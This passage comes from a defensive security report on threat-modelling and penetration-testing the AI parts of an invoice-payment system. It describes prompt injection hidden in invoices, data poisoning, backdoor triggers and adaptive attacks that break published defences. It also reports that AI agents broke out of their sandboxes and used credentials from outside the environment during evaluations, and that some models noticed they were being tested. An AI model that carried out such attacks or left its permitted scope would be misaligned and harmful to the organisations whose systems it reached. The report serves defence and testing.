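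A perturbed scan is similar, because a supplier is allowed to send any image. STRIDE also has no category for a component that is sometimes wrong even when nobody is attacking it. An access check should refuse every unauthorised user, but a fraud model will always miss some forgeries, and an attacker only has to find out which ones it misses.

Threat modellers can fill much of this gap by also asking who can influence what each model learns and what happens if it gives the worst possible answer. At worst, the text classifier puts a bill under the wrong account code, while the fraud model lets a payment to a thief go through.

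### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the tax-system and Proofpoint cases, sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques for achieving them. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that conventional security models are still essential but do not fully capture the attack paths AI introduces.

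The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly, and MITRE now updates it monthly. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the training company EC-Council, lists 16 tactics, 178 techniques, 68 case studies and 37 mitigations. In September 2025 there were 112 techniques, including sub-techniques, and 33 case studies, according to a copy of MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A company that checked its system against ATLAS then would have missed more than a third of the techniques listed now.

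For an invoice system, only the relevant techniques need review, not all 178. *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), by the security monitoring company Expel, recommends listing every model in use, including those accessed through other firms' interfaces, and then matching each to the relevant tactics. ATLAS includes one tactic that ATT&CK lacks, which is gaining access to the model itself. For the vision component, this means asking whether an attacker could get a copy to practise on.

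ATLAS also labels techniques by the evidence behind them. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in research, *demonstrated* means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and *realized* means a real attacker has used it. The label helps estimate likelihood, but it does not measure frequency, so a technique that one gang used in 2018 has the same label as one that criminals use every day.

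ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI, so a team modelling threats to a payment system also needs a source on fraud. MITRE CTID, a research centre that MITRE runs with companies, publishes the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), a similar catalogue of fraudsters' methods.

### What the OWASP lists add

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes two lists of ten risks. The current list for language-model applications dates from August 2026. The current list for agentic applications came out in December 2025, though it has 2026 in its title. The two columns are ranked separately, so entries in the same row may be unrelated.

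| Rank | Language-model applications | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
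| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the language-model list is for models used as a component of an application, and the agentic list is for models that use tools, keep memories and trigger further actions. The supplier-query model belongs under both because it looks up records and opens tickets. The invoice company's other three models are predictive, so a team that used only these two lists would probably miss most of the threats to them. OWASP has a separate list for machine learning in general.

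If the company uses STRIDE alone, it might miss the threat of unbounded consumption, in which an attacker sends requests that cost almost nothing to make but are expensive for the model to process. The service may keep running, so nobody notices the problem until the vendor's bill arrives. Limiting the number of requests is not enough if one long document costs as much to process as a thousand short questions. Invicti reports that OWASP now calls for spending caps and controls that count tokens.

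Human-agent trust exploitation is another threat. A clerk who would distrust a stranger's e-mail about a new bank account may approve the same request when the company's own assistant presents it as a ticket. The ticket should therefore include the original e-mail and the sender's address.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it to too many functions, permissions or independent decisions. The agentic list has a matching principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) explains as meaning that an agent should have the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

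The agentic list has less evidence behind it than its publicity suggests. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say that its risks are not theoretical, but they name an example for only six of the ten. One of these, EchoLeak, was a demonstration by researchers. A team can still use the list to check for gaps, but should not take its order as a measure of how often such attacks happen.

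### Ten threats to the invoice system

The next table applies all this to the company as it started out, with few of the controls that would suit it. The company compares payments with orders and deliveries once a month.

| Threat | Entry point | Attacker access | Consequence | Existing control | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False bank change | E-mail or ticket | Knows the name of a real supplier | Supplier's payments go to a thief | A clerk edits the record | No call-back |
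| 2. Stolen bot login | Script, backup or orchestrator | Bot's password | Many false payments | Monthly comparison | No daily cap |
| 3. Forged invoice | Mailbox | An e-mail address | One payment under 5,000 euros | Fraud model | No match with an order before payment |
| 4. Malicious library | Public registry | Control of a publisher's release | Theft of stored credentials | Registry's malware scans | Company installs new versions at once |
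| 5. Dishonest employee | Supplier records and orders | Normal staff rights | False invoices look genuine | Activity log | One person can create both the order and the supplier |
| 6. Hidden instruction | E-mail or invoice text | Any supplier | Leak of competitors' prices | System prompt | Lookup accepts any supplier number |
| 7. False policy document | Reference archive | Any supplier who can upload | Other suppliers get false advice | None | Policies and uploads share one archive |
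| 8. Costly requests | Mailbox or query model | An e-mail address | Delays and a high bill | Limit on file size | No spending cap |
| 9. Poisoned corrections | Retraining | Months of real deliveries | Later forgeries get low scores | Clerks check referred invoices | No cap on examples per supplier |
| 10. Perturbed scan | Vision component | A copy of the model, or many queries | Wrong amount or account | Fraud model | Nobody looks at most small invoices |

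The threats are listed in order of expected yearly loss, which is how many times a year the company expects the attack to succeed, multiplied by the loss each time. The figures below are invented, and a real company would use its own records and its insurer's experience where it could.

| Threat | Successes | Loss each time (euros) | Expected yearly loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False bank change | 1 a year | 60,000 | 60,000 |
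| 2. Stolen bot login | 1 in 20 years | 980,000 | 49,000 |
| 3. Forged invoice | 6 a year | 4,900 | 29,400 |
| 4. Malicious library | 1 in 40 years | 1,000,000 | 25,000 |
| 5. Dishonest employee | 1 in 10 years | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| 6. Hidden instruction | 1 in 2 years | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 7. False policy document | 1 in 10 years | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 8. Costly requests | 1 a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
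| 9. Poisoned corrections | 1 in 50 years | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 10. Perturbed scan | 1 in 50 years | 20,000 | 400 |

The false bank change comes first because it takes only one convincing e-mail and diverts large payments. A clerk asked to approve 30,000 euros sees a genuine invoice from a genuine supplier, and the account matches the record. The perturbed scan comes last because a thief can get the same money with less work by forging an ordinary invoice. An attacker who uses poisoning has to trade honestly for months before earning anything from the attack.

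Some of these rankings are sensitive to the estimated frequencies. If thieves steal the bot's login once in 40 years instead of once in 20, that threat drops from second place to fourth. If hidden instructions succeed five times a year, they move from sixth to second. The company has had little experience with hidden instructions, so that estimate needs the most work. Perturbed scans would stay in the lower half even if they were ten times as frequent.

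An average can also obscure a single loss large enough to ruin a company. A company with 500,000 euros in reserve might survive eight bad bank changes but not one theft of 980,000 euros through a stolen login, so it would be right to put the stolen login first.

Because controls differ in cost, the order in which to fund them differs slightly from the order of the threats. Calling back the 40 suppliers who change banks each month takes 80 hours a year, which costs 3,200 euros at 40 euros an hour. If the calls prevent nine in ten false bank changes, they save 54,000 euros. If adversarial training causes 100 extra misreadings a month, correcting them at five minutes each costs 4,000 euros a year, ten times the expected loss from perturbed scans.

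### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Putting perturbed scans last goes against the emphasis of much academic research, and people in the field disagree about whether that emphasis is right. Most researchers called a network robust if it correctly classified a certain share of altered test examples, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how this measure applied to real deployments, where attackers also have other methods.

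The best-known version of the argument is *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), a collaboration between industry and academia by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. The phishing pages with cropped or blurred images fit this view.

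*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network break-ins. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or query it freely, and its features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them one at a time. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks impose a heavy burden on these systems and bring little benefit.

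Much of this holds for the company's fraud model, but less of it applies to a vision component that anyone can download. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if a perturbed scan led to a false payment, the company would probably record it as a misreading or an ordinary fraud. Few accounts departments would examine the scan's pixels.

The main reply concerns cost. An attempt is worth making when its chance of success p, multiplied by the gain G, exceeds its cost c. With G = 4,900 euros and a forgery that takes 40 euros' worth of work, p must be above 0.8%. If a program produces the forgery for 40 cents, 0.008% is enough. Repetition also helps the attacker, since the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

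1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 70 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who sees the results can also learn from failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker without access to the model's gradients could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. In the paper's own gradient-based attack, trying more candidates at each step helped, but only up to a point.

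The formula assumes that failures cost the attacker nothing. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of getting him blocked for good. His chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

With p = 1% and d = 10%, this is only about 9%, however many attempts he plans. That figure assumes a known supplier with one account. A stranger who uses a new address each time can carry on after being blocked, so the company should look for similar invoices from different senders as well as repeated failures by one sender.

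Ease of repetition is therefore a good reason to worry about forged invoices and hidden instructions, which a program can vary endlessly. It is a weaker reason to rank perturbed scans higher, which fits with Apruzzese's claim that attackers prefer simple methods. That could change if someone released a program that let attackers make perturbed invoices easily, without understanding gradients.

### Votes and incident counts

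There is a similar disagreement in OWASP's language-model list. For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of incidents. Invicti reports that 7,714 incidents were taken from public vulnerability databases and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working, but the count would be just as low if few criminals had tried. Some prompt injections may also be recorded under another heading. EchoLeak, for example, was both a prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive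 information.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents, and it ended up seventh. It can cost a company money just as an attack would, even when there is no attacker. For example, if the query model invents a payment date, a supplier may stop deliveries.

Neither ranking can replace the invoice company's own estimate. A vulnerability database mostly lists reported flaws, so the number of entries does not measure thefts or euros lost. The experts who voted do not know what the company's query model is allowed to do.

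### Do companies do this work?

The usual starting point is *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020), which interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems, before language models were common in offices. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, consulting and health care. Most built their models with standard toolkits, ten used machine learning as a service, and only two built their systems from scratch.

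*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that Kumar's team found most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders in their sample lacked the skills to secure these systems. The sample was small and left out start-ups, but it favoured organisations with mature machine-learning programmes and strong reasons to care about security, so the average company of the time was probably no better prepared. A later study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness, because practitioners put functionality first.

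*Comparative Insights* includes new interviews with people in industry. One of its hypotheses was that companies' security policies now deal properly with attacks on models, so researchers still considered this an open question in February 2026.

Other recent evidence comes mostly from people who sell or promote security. Keren Katz, who co-leads OWASP's agentic list and works for the security company Tenable, said in OWASP (2025) that companies often do not realise agents are running in their environments. If so, their threat models are incomplete from the first step. Expel says most teams find gaps around model access and data poisoning, but gives no figures. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or turn threat modelling into a box-ticking exercise.

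Interest is high. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its new language-model list in 48 hours. Cunningham and Dotter thank JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Lloyds, among others, for contributing to ATLAS, so large banks are evidently working on the problem. But downloading a list does not show that a company has used it, and none of these sources reports how many companies have diagrammed their own data flows and ranked their own threats.

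## What can penetration testing establish about an AI component?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. Based on the invoice company's ranking of threats, the testers begin with false bank changes and the bot's login rather than perturbed scans. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, especially against a model, which may ignore a hidden instruction 99 times and follow it the next time.

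### Scope, environment and data

The scope of the test should consist of yes-or-no questions. Can a stranger with only an e-mail address cause a payment to an account not in the supplier records? Can one supplier obtain another's prices? Can someone with the bot's login pay out more than the daily cap? The company gives written permission that names the systems and dates. It also needs permission from the vendor that hosts its language model, because the testers will be attacking the vendor's service too.

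The testers work on a copy of the system with the same model files, system prompt, thresholds and software versions. The copy has its own passwords, its mail server delivers only to test addresses, and a program replaces the bank and records payments without sending money. A firewall blocks all other outgoing traffic except calls to the hosted model.

The firewall matters more if the testers use AI agents as attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude, its language model, reached the internet during security evaluations and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Newer models seem to do this less. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude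 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But 3.1% is still too high for a company to rely on telling the agent to stay in scope.

The test invoices should come from invented suppliers. If the testers need real invoices for their layouts, the company should first replace the names, prices and bank details. The invented data should look ordinary. An invoice from "Test Supplier 1" for 1,234.56 euros may give a misleading result, because the output of some models now includes remarks that they are probably in a test. Help Net Security reports that such remarks were more common from Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 than from any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic considers the two models' real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result.

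A test copy of a bot may lack permissions that the real bot has, such as inherited access to a payroll folder. An administrator should therefore export the real bot's permissions so the testers can compare them with the copy's.

The testers and the company agree in advance to stop if:

- real personal data or a working password turns up in the copy
- any traffic reaches a live system or an unapproved outside address
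- the bill for the hosted model passes an agreed limit
- someone finds traces of a genuine intruder

Once a dummy payment goes through, the testers stop that line of attack, record how they got it through, and move on to the next question.

### Which tests need machine-learning tools

| Part | Ordinary security test | Machine-learning test |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and vision component | Send damaged and oversized files | Perturb scans, then compress and resize them |
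| Text classifier | Check that the software removes invisible characters | Search for synonyms and look-alike letters that change the account code |
| Fraud model | Look for scores in replies and headers | Search the fields a supplier controls for a low score |
| Language model | Call the lookup directly with another supplier's number | Hide instructions in e-mails, invoices and archive documents |
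| Retraining | Try to edit corrections or swap a model file | Plant a known trigger in a copy and count the examples it takes |
| Bot and orchestrator | Try old logins, known flaws and payments above the cap | None, as the bot's steps are fixed |

Ordinary tests of the software around a language model often give clearer answers than tests of the model itself. For example, testers can call a lookup function directly, as if an injected instruction had already succeeded, and request another supplier's records. If the function rejects the request, it will reject the same request tomorrow, and a programmer can read the code to see why. Testing whether the model follows the injected instruction gives only a rate, which may change with the wording of the invoice that contains it or when the vendor next updates the model.

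For the ordinary tests, OWASP publishes the *Web Security Testing Guide*, and the free program ZAP scans web applications for common flaws. OWASP also publishes an *AI Testing Guide* and a guide to red teaming generative AI (testing by people who play the attacker). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, contains attacks on image models and on models that score records, and TextAttack contains attacks on text classifiers. For the language model, NVIDIA's garak runs a large collection of known attacks, while Microsoft's PyRIT can revise an attack over several turns. A team can also adapt AgentDojo to its own tasks. All of these are open source.

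A commercial language model may refuse to write attacks for penetration testers. The safeguards on Claude Haiku 5.5 block penetration testing, although security professionals can apply for looser restrictions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*).

### From an e-mail to a dummy payment

In the full-chain test, the testers email a forged invoice for 4,900 euros to the copied mailbox and try to get the money sent to the stand-in bank. They do not intervene while the system processes the invoice. They record what the vision component extracted, which account code and fraud score the invoice got, whether it went to a clerk, and what the bot typed.

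Multiplying the results of separate tests is a poor substitute for testing the steps together. Suppose 20% of perturbed scans produce the wrong amount, 30% of forged invoices get a low fraud score, and 5% of wrong amounts pass the comparison with the purchase order. If the three steps were independent, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.3% of attempts would succeed. But the true rate would be lower if a perturbation strong enough to change the amount also garbled the supplier's name and raised the fraud score. It would be higher if an attacker chose an amount that both kept the fraud score low and fell within the comparison's tolerance.

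A test should count an attack as successful when the stand-in bank records a payment or a competitor's price appears in a reply. Some tests use a language model to judge whether an attack worked. This saves time when there are thousands of transcripts, but the model can make mistakes or itself be manipulated by an attack.

For each test, the testers' report should list the model's version and settings, what the attacker knew, and the numbers of attempts and successes. It should also explain which attempts count. In its browser tests, Anthropic counts only attacks that the model encountered, so never opening the malicious page does not count as resisting the attack. After a weakness is fixed, the testers should repeat the attack and try variations on it, since the fix may block only the exact version they reported.

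### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose the testers hide an instruction in 300 invoices and the language model never follows it. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 300 attempts in a test fail, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. This does not show that the attack can never succeed. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

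| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound also assumes that the 300 attempts resemble the ones a real attacker would make. If the testers used 20 different invoices with 15 wordings each, and the wordings on one invoice tend to succeed or fail together, they have closer to 20 independent results than 300. With 20, the bound would be 14%. Testing more invoices with fewer wordings each is usually better.

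The team should decide the number of attempts before testing begins. If the testers keep adjusting the system prompt and rerunning the same 300 invoices until no attack succeeds, the result mostly shows that they have tuned the prompt to those invoices.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and correlated attempts

Published figures for language models show the same problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100.

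| Attempts | Expected if independent | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which is lower than the same formula applied to the average rate. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. Then 4.7% of single attempts would succeed, and an attack would succeed within ten attempts in 34% of scenarios and within 100 in 63%. These results are very close to the published figures, although other mixtures would fit too.

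Repeated attempts against the invoice company help an attacker less than they would if the attempts were independent. But an attacker who has found a wording that works can probably use it again, and the next attempt will then have a much better chance of success than 4.7%.

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, the security firm Gray Swan took the attacks from a competition among thousands of expert testers and picked those that worked on several models. An average supplier's first attempt would presumably succeed less often. The card also separates indirect injection from a combined test that includes direct injection and attempts to make the model produce prohibited content. Attacks succeeded more often in the combined test. The title of the announcement's chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", does not make clear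 which test it shows. If it shows the combined test, 63% overstates how often hidden text in an invoice would succeed.

### Newer models

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5, which came from a different set of attacks and allowed 100 attempts.

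The ranking also depends on the task. In a second test, the models used a web browser while an attacker placed instructions in the pages. The next table combines Schneier's figures with those in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The browser figures are for models that reason at length before acting and have no additional safeguards.

| Model | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | Browser test, share of attacks that succeeded |
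|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |

Sonnet 5 has the worst result in the first test and the best in the second. Results for the older Opus 4.6 varied even more. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against it in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. A company that chose a model by one of these results could easily choose the wrong one for its task.

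Safeguards around the model also change the result, cutting the browser rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, evidently with the safeguards on. By the formula above, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The invoice company needs to know whether its contract includes these safeguards.

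Some published tests use few scenarios. In the screen-operating test for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rates after 200 attempts were 0%, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%. These are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic added safeguards, a difference of one scenario if there were 14. Even if no attack succeeded in 14 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

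Opus 5 is no longer the newest model. Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, is a cheap model that might suit a supplier-query service. It largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and screen-operating tests. Pogorelec adds that Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a screen.

### Attackers who adapt

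A fixed test uses the same attacks on every system, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and adjusts each attempt based on the result of the last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

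One study tested defences with four kinds of attack. The first used gradients, and the second trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success. The third was an automated search that kept the most promising attempts and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers together succeeded in every case. A company that can afford only an automated scan is therefore likely to miss some weaknesses.

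Two of the 12 defences resemble ones the invoice company might have chosen. Marking outside text had stopped about 99% of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Against a later version of SecAlign, the training method, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Four detectors that screen a model's input or output did little better, and the most resistant still let 71% of attacks through. CaMeL, which restricts what the model's tools may do with untrusted data, was not among the 12.

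Nasr and colleagues intended a worst case, so these percentages don't estimate what a dishonest supplier would achieve. They followed cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Their attackers had plenty of computing time and, against detectors, received the confidence score after every attempt, whereas a supplier sees at most a reply by e-mail. They also think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. They object to treating a low score on a fixed test as evidence of security, because a test can show that a defence is broken but not that it is secure.

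Within weeks, Anthropic accepted the point in its system card for Opus 4.5, which cites the study, warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, and adds tests with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan. In coding tasks, Shade's success rate rose from 0.3% on the first attempt to 10.0% within 200 attempts against Opus 4.5, and from 17.7% to 70.0% against Sonnet 4.5. So adaptive attacks work better against some models than others, and training can make a large difference. Other developers have been slower. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 shows that the company tested prompt injection in one place and with attacks it already knew.

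Willison, looking at the same progress, doubts that training models to resist injection is the right approach. Like David C, he wants applications designed on the assumption that an attacker will get through. Anthropic's test measures how often injection succeeds against the model, while a test based on Willison's position would assume that an injection has succeeded and examine what the attacker can then do. The invoice company needs the second test more, because it can fix its own permissions but not its vendor's model.

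For the first kind of test, the company should tell the testers which filters and markers it uses and give them several days to revise their attacks. It should also keep the fixed collection, because rerunning it after each update takes little effort and will catch an old weakness that has returned.

### Why an unknown backdoor usually stays hidden

Testers can find a backdoor by trial only if they try its trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possible sequences. Trying them all at a rate of a million a day would take more than 2,700 years.

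An adaptive search is unlikely to help testers find a backdoor's trigger. When they look for an adversarial input, they can treat a slightly lower fraud score as a sign that they are getting closer. With a well-made backdoor, an invoice that contains two of the trigger's three words may get a normal score, so testers see no sign of progress until all three are present.

The upper bound for failed attempts does not help either. If a million ordinary invoices produced no suspicious result, the bound would be 0.0003%, but it would apply only to invoices without the trigger.

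Testers can do more if they have the model's files. A scanner like Microsoft's, which extracts memorised training text and tries it as a trigger, has far fewer candidate triggers to search. The company can check such a scanner by planting several different triggers in some copies of its text model, leaving other copies clean, and having a colleague scan them all without knowing which are which. This measures how well the scanner finds backdoors like the planted ones, but an attacker may have built another kind.

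Testers can more easily check whether an attacker could plant a backdoor than whether a model already contains one. They can send harmless invoices containing an unusual phrase to the copied mailbox, have a clerk release them, retrain the copied fraud model and measure how much the phrase lowers a forged invoice's fraud score. If fifty such invoices create a backdoor and a cap of ten per supplier prevents it, the company has learned that its retraining is vulnerable to this attack and that the cap can stop it. The test doesn't show whether the company's existing models contain backdoors.

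### Testing under DORA

EU law requires some companies to carry out such tests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other financial firms since January 2025. It does not cover ordinary companies just because they pay invoices.

Under DORA, all but the smallest firms must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year, using methods such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. Firms that the authorities select, mainly large or systemically important ones, must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, specialists study which criminals or states are likely to attack the firm and then imitate their methods on its live systems. The detailed rules require at least twelve weeks of active attack.

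Neither level has a separate requirement for AI components, which fall under DORA as part of the firm's information systems. The yearly duty therefore covers a bank's fraud model if the model supports payments or another critical function. For the threat-led test, the firm must identify all the systems behind such functions, including outsourced ones, and then propose a scope for the authority to approve. That scope could include a vendor-hosted language model, in which case DORA requires the firm to secure the vendor's participation.

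But a bank can meet the duty without anyone attacking the model itself. If the threat research points to gangs that steal passwords, the testers will steal a password, log in as the bot and release a payment, and they may never give the fraud model an adversarial input. That may be a realistic test, given how criminals seem to work, but it doesn't measure how easily a forged record or a hidden instruction gets through. The bank would have to include those attacks in its yearly tests.

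Tests on a live AI component can also be harder to undo than tests on ordinary software. When testers break into a server, the bank can delete their accounts and files afterwards. But if their invoices enter the fraud model's training data, the model may keep what it learned from them. The bank has to mark the test invoices so that it can remove them before the next retraining, but the mark must stay out of the text and fields that the model reads, or it could become a trigger.

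## Does ongoing model validation detect an attack?

A penetration test covers only the models in use that week, and the invoice company replaces three of them every month. Model validation means independently checking, before use and repeatedly afterwards, that a model does its job. It is good at detecting an attack that makes a model worse at everything. But an attack that changes the answers for 20 invoices in 10,000 is too small to notice in the usual monthly figures, so the company needs other checks to find it.

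### The US guidance on model risk

Banks have validated models for longer than most companies because they use them to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. In April 2026 the three US federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The invoice company isn't a bank, but it can use the same methods. Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts:

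- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. A validator of the fraud model might ask whether clerks' corrections are a fair sample of all invoices, and could notice at this point that suppliers influence the training data.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the model's output matches what later happened. In back-testing, for example, the validator runs the model on last year's invoices and counts how many of the known frauds it flags.
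- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. At the invoice company, the data scientist who retrains the fraud model should not be the person who approves it.

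SR 26-2 deals with flawed assumptions, poor data, changed conditions and misuse, but does not mention attackers or tampering. The problems it covers tend to affect many cases at once, whereas an attacker can pick exactly the cases that the validator's tests leave out. Regulators know about the problem. A risk report by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists data poisoning among the difficulties of advanced AI and describes the industry's validation methods as still evolving, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

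The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Language models and bots

The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this is narrower than the 2011 definition. The new definition leaves out deterministic rule-based software, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. If the invoice company were a large bank, SR 26-2 would clearly cover its fraud model, and probably its text classifier and a conventional vision component, but not the language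 model that replies to strangers or the bot that makes payments.

American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but that putting nothing in its place is dangerous. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called the request "planned" in July. The regulators seem not to have issued it by mid-November, when Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) listed recent regulatory steps without mentioning one.

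On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), it creates no new expectations and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may classify a system by its autonomy and the possible consequences of its actions, rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By this standard, a payment bot deserves more attention than a text classifier, although SR 26-2 covers the classifier and not the bot.

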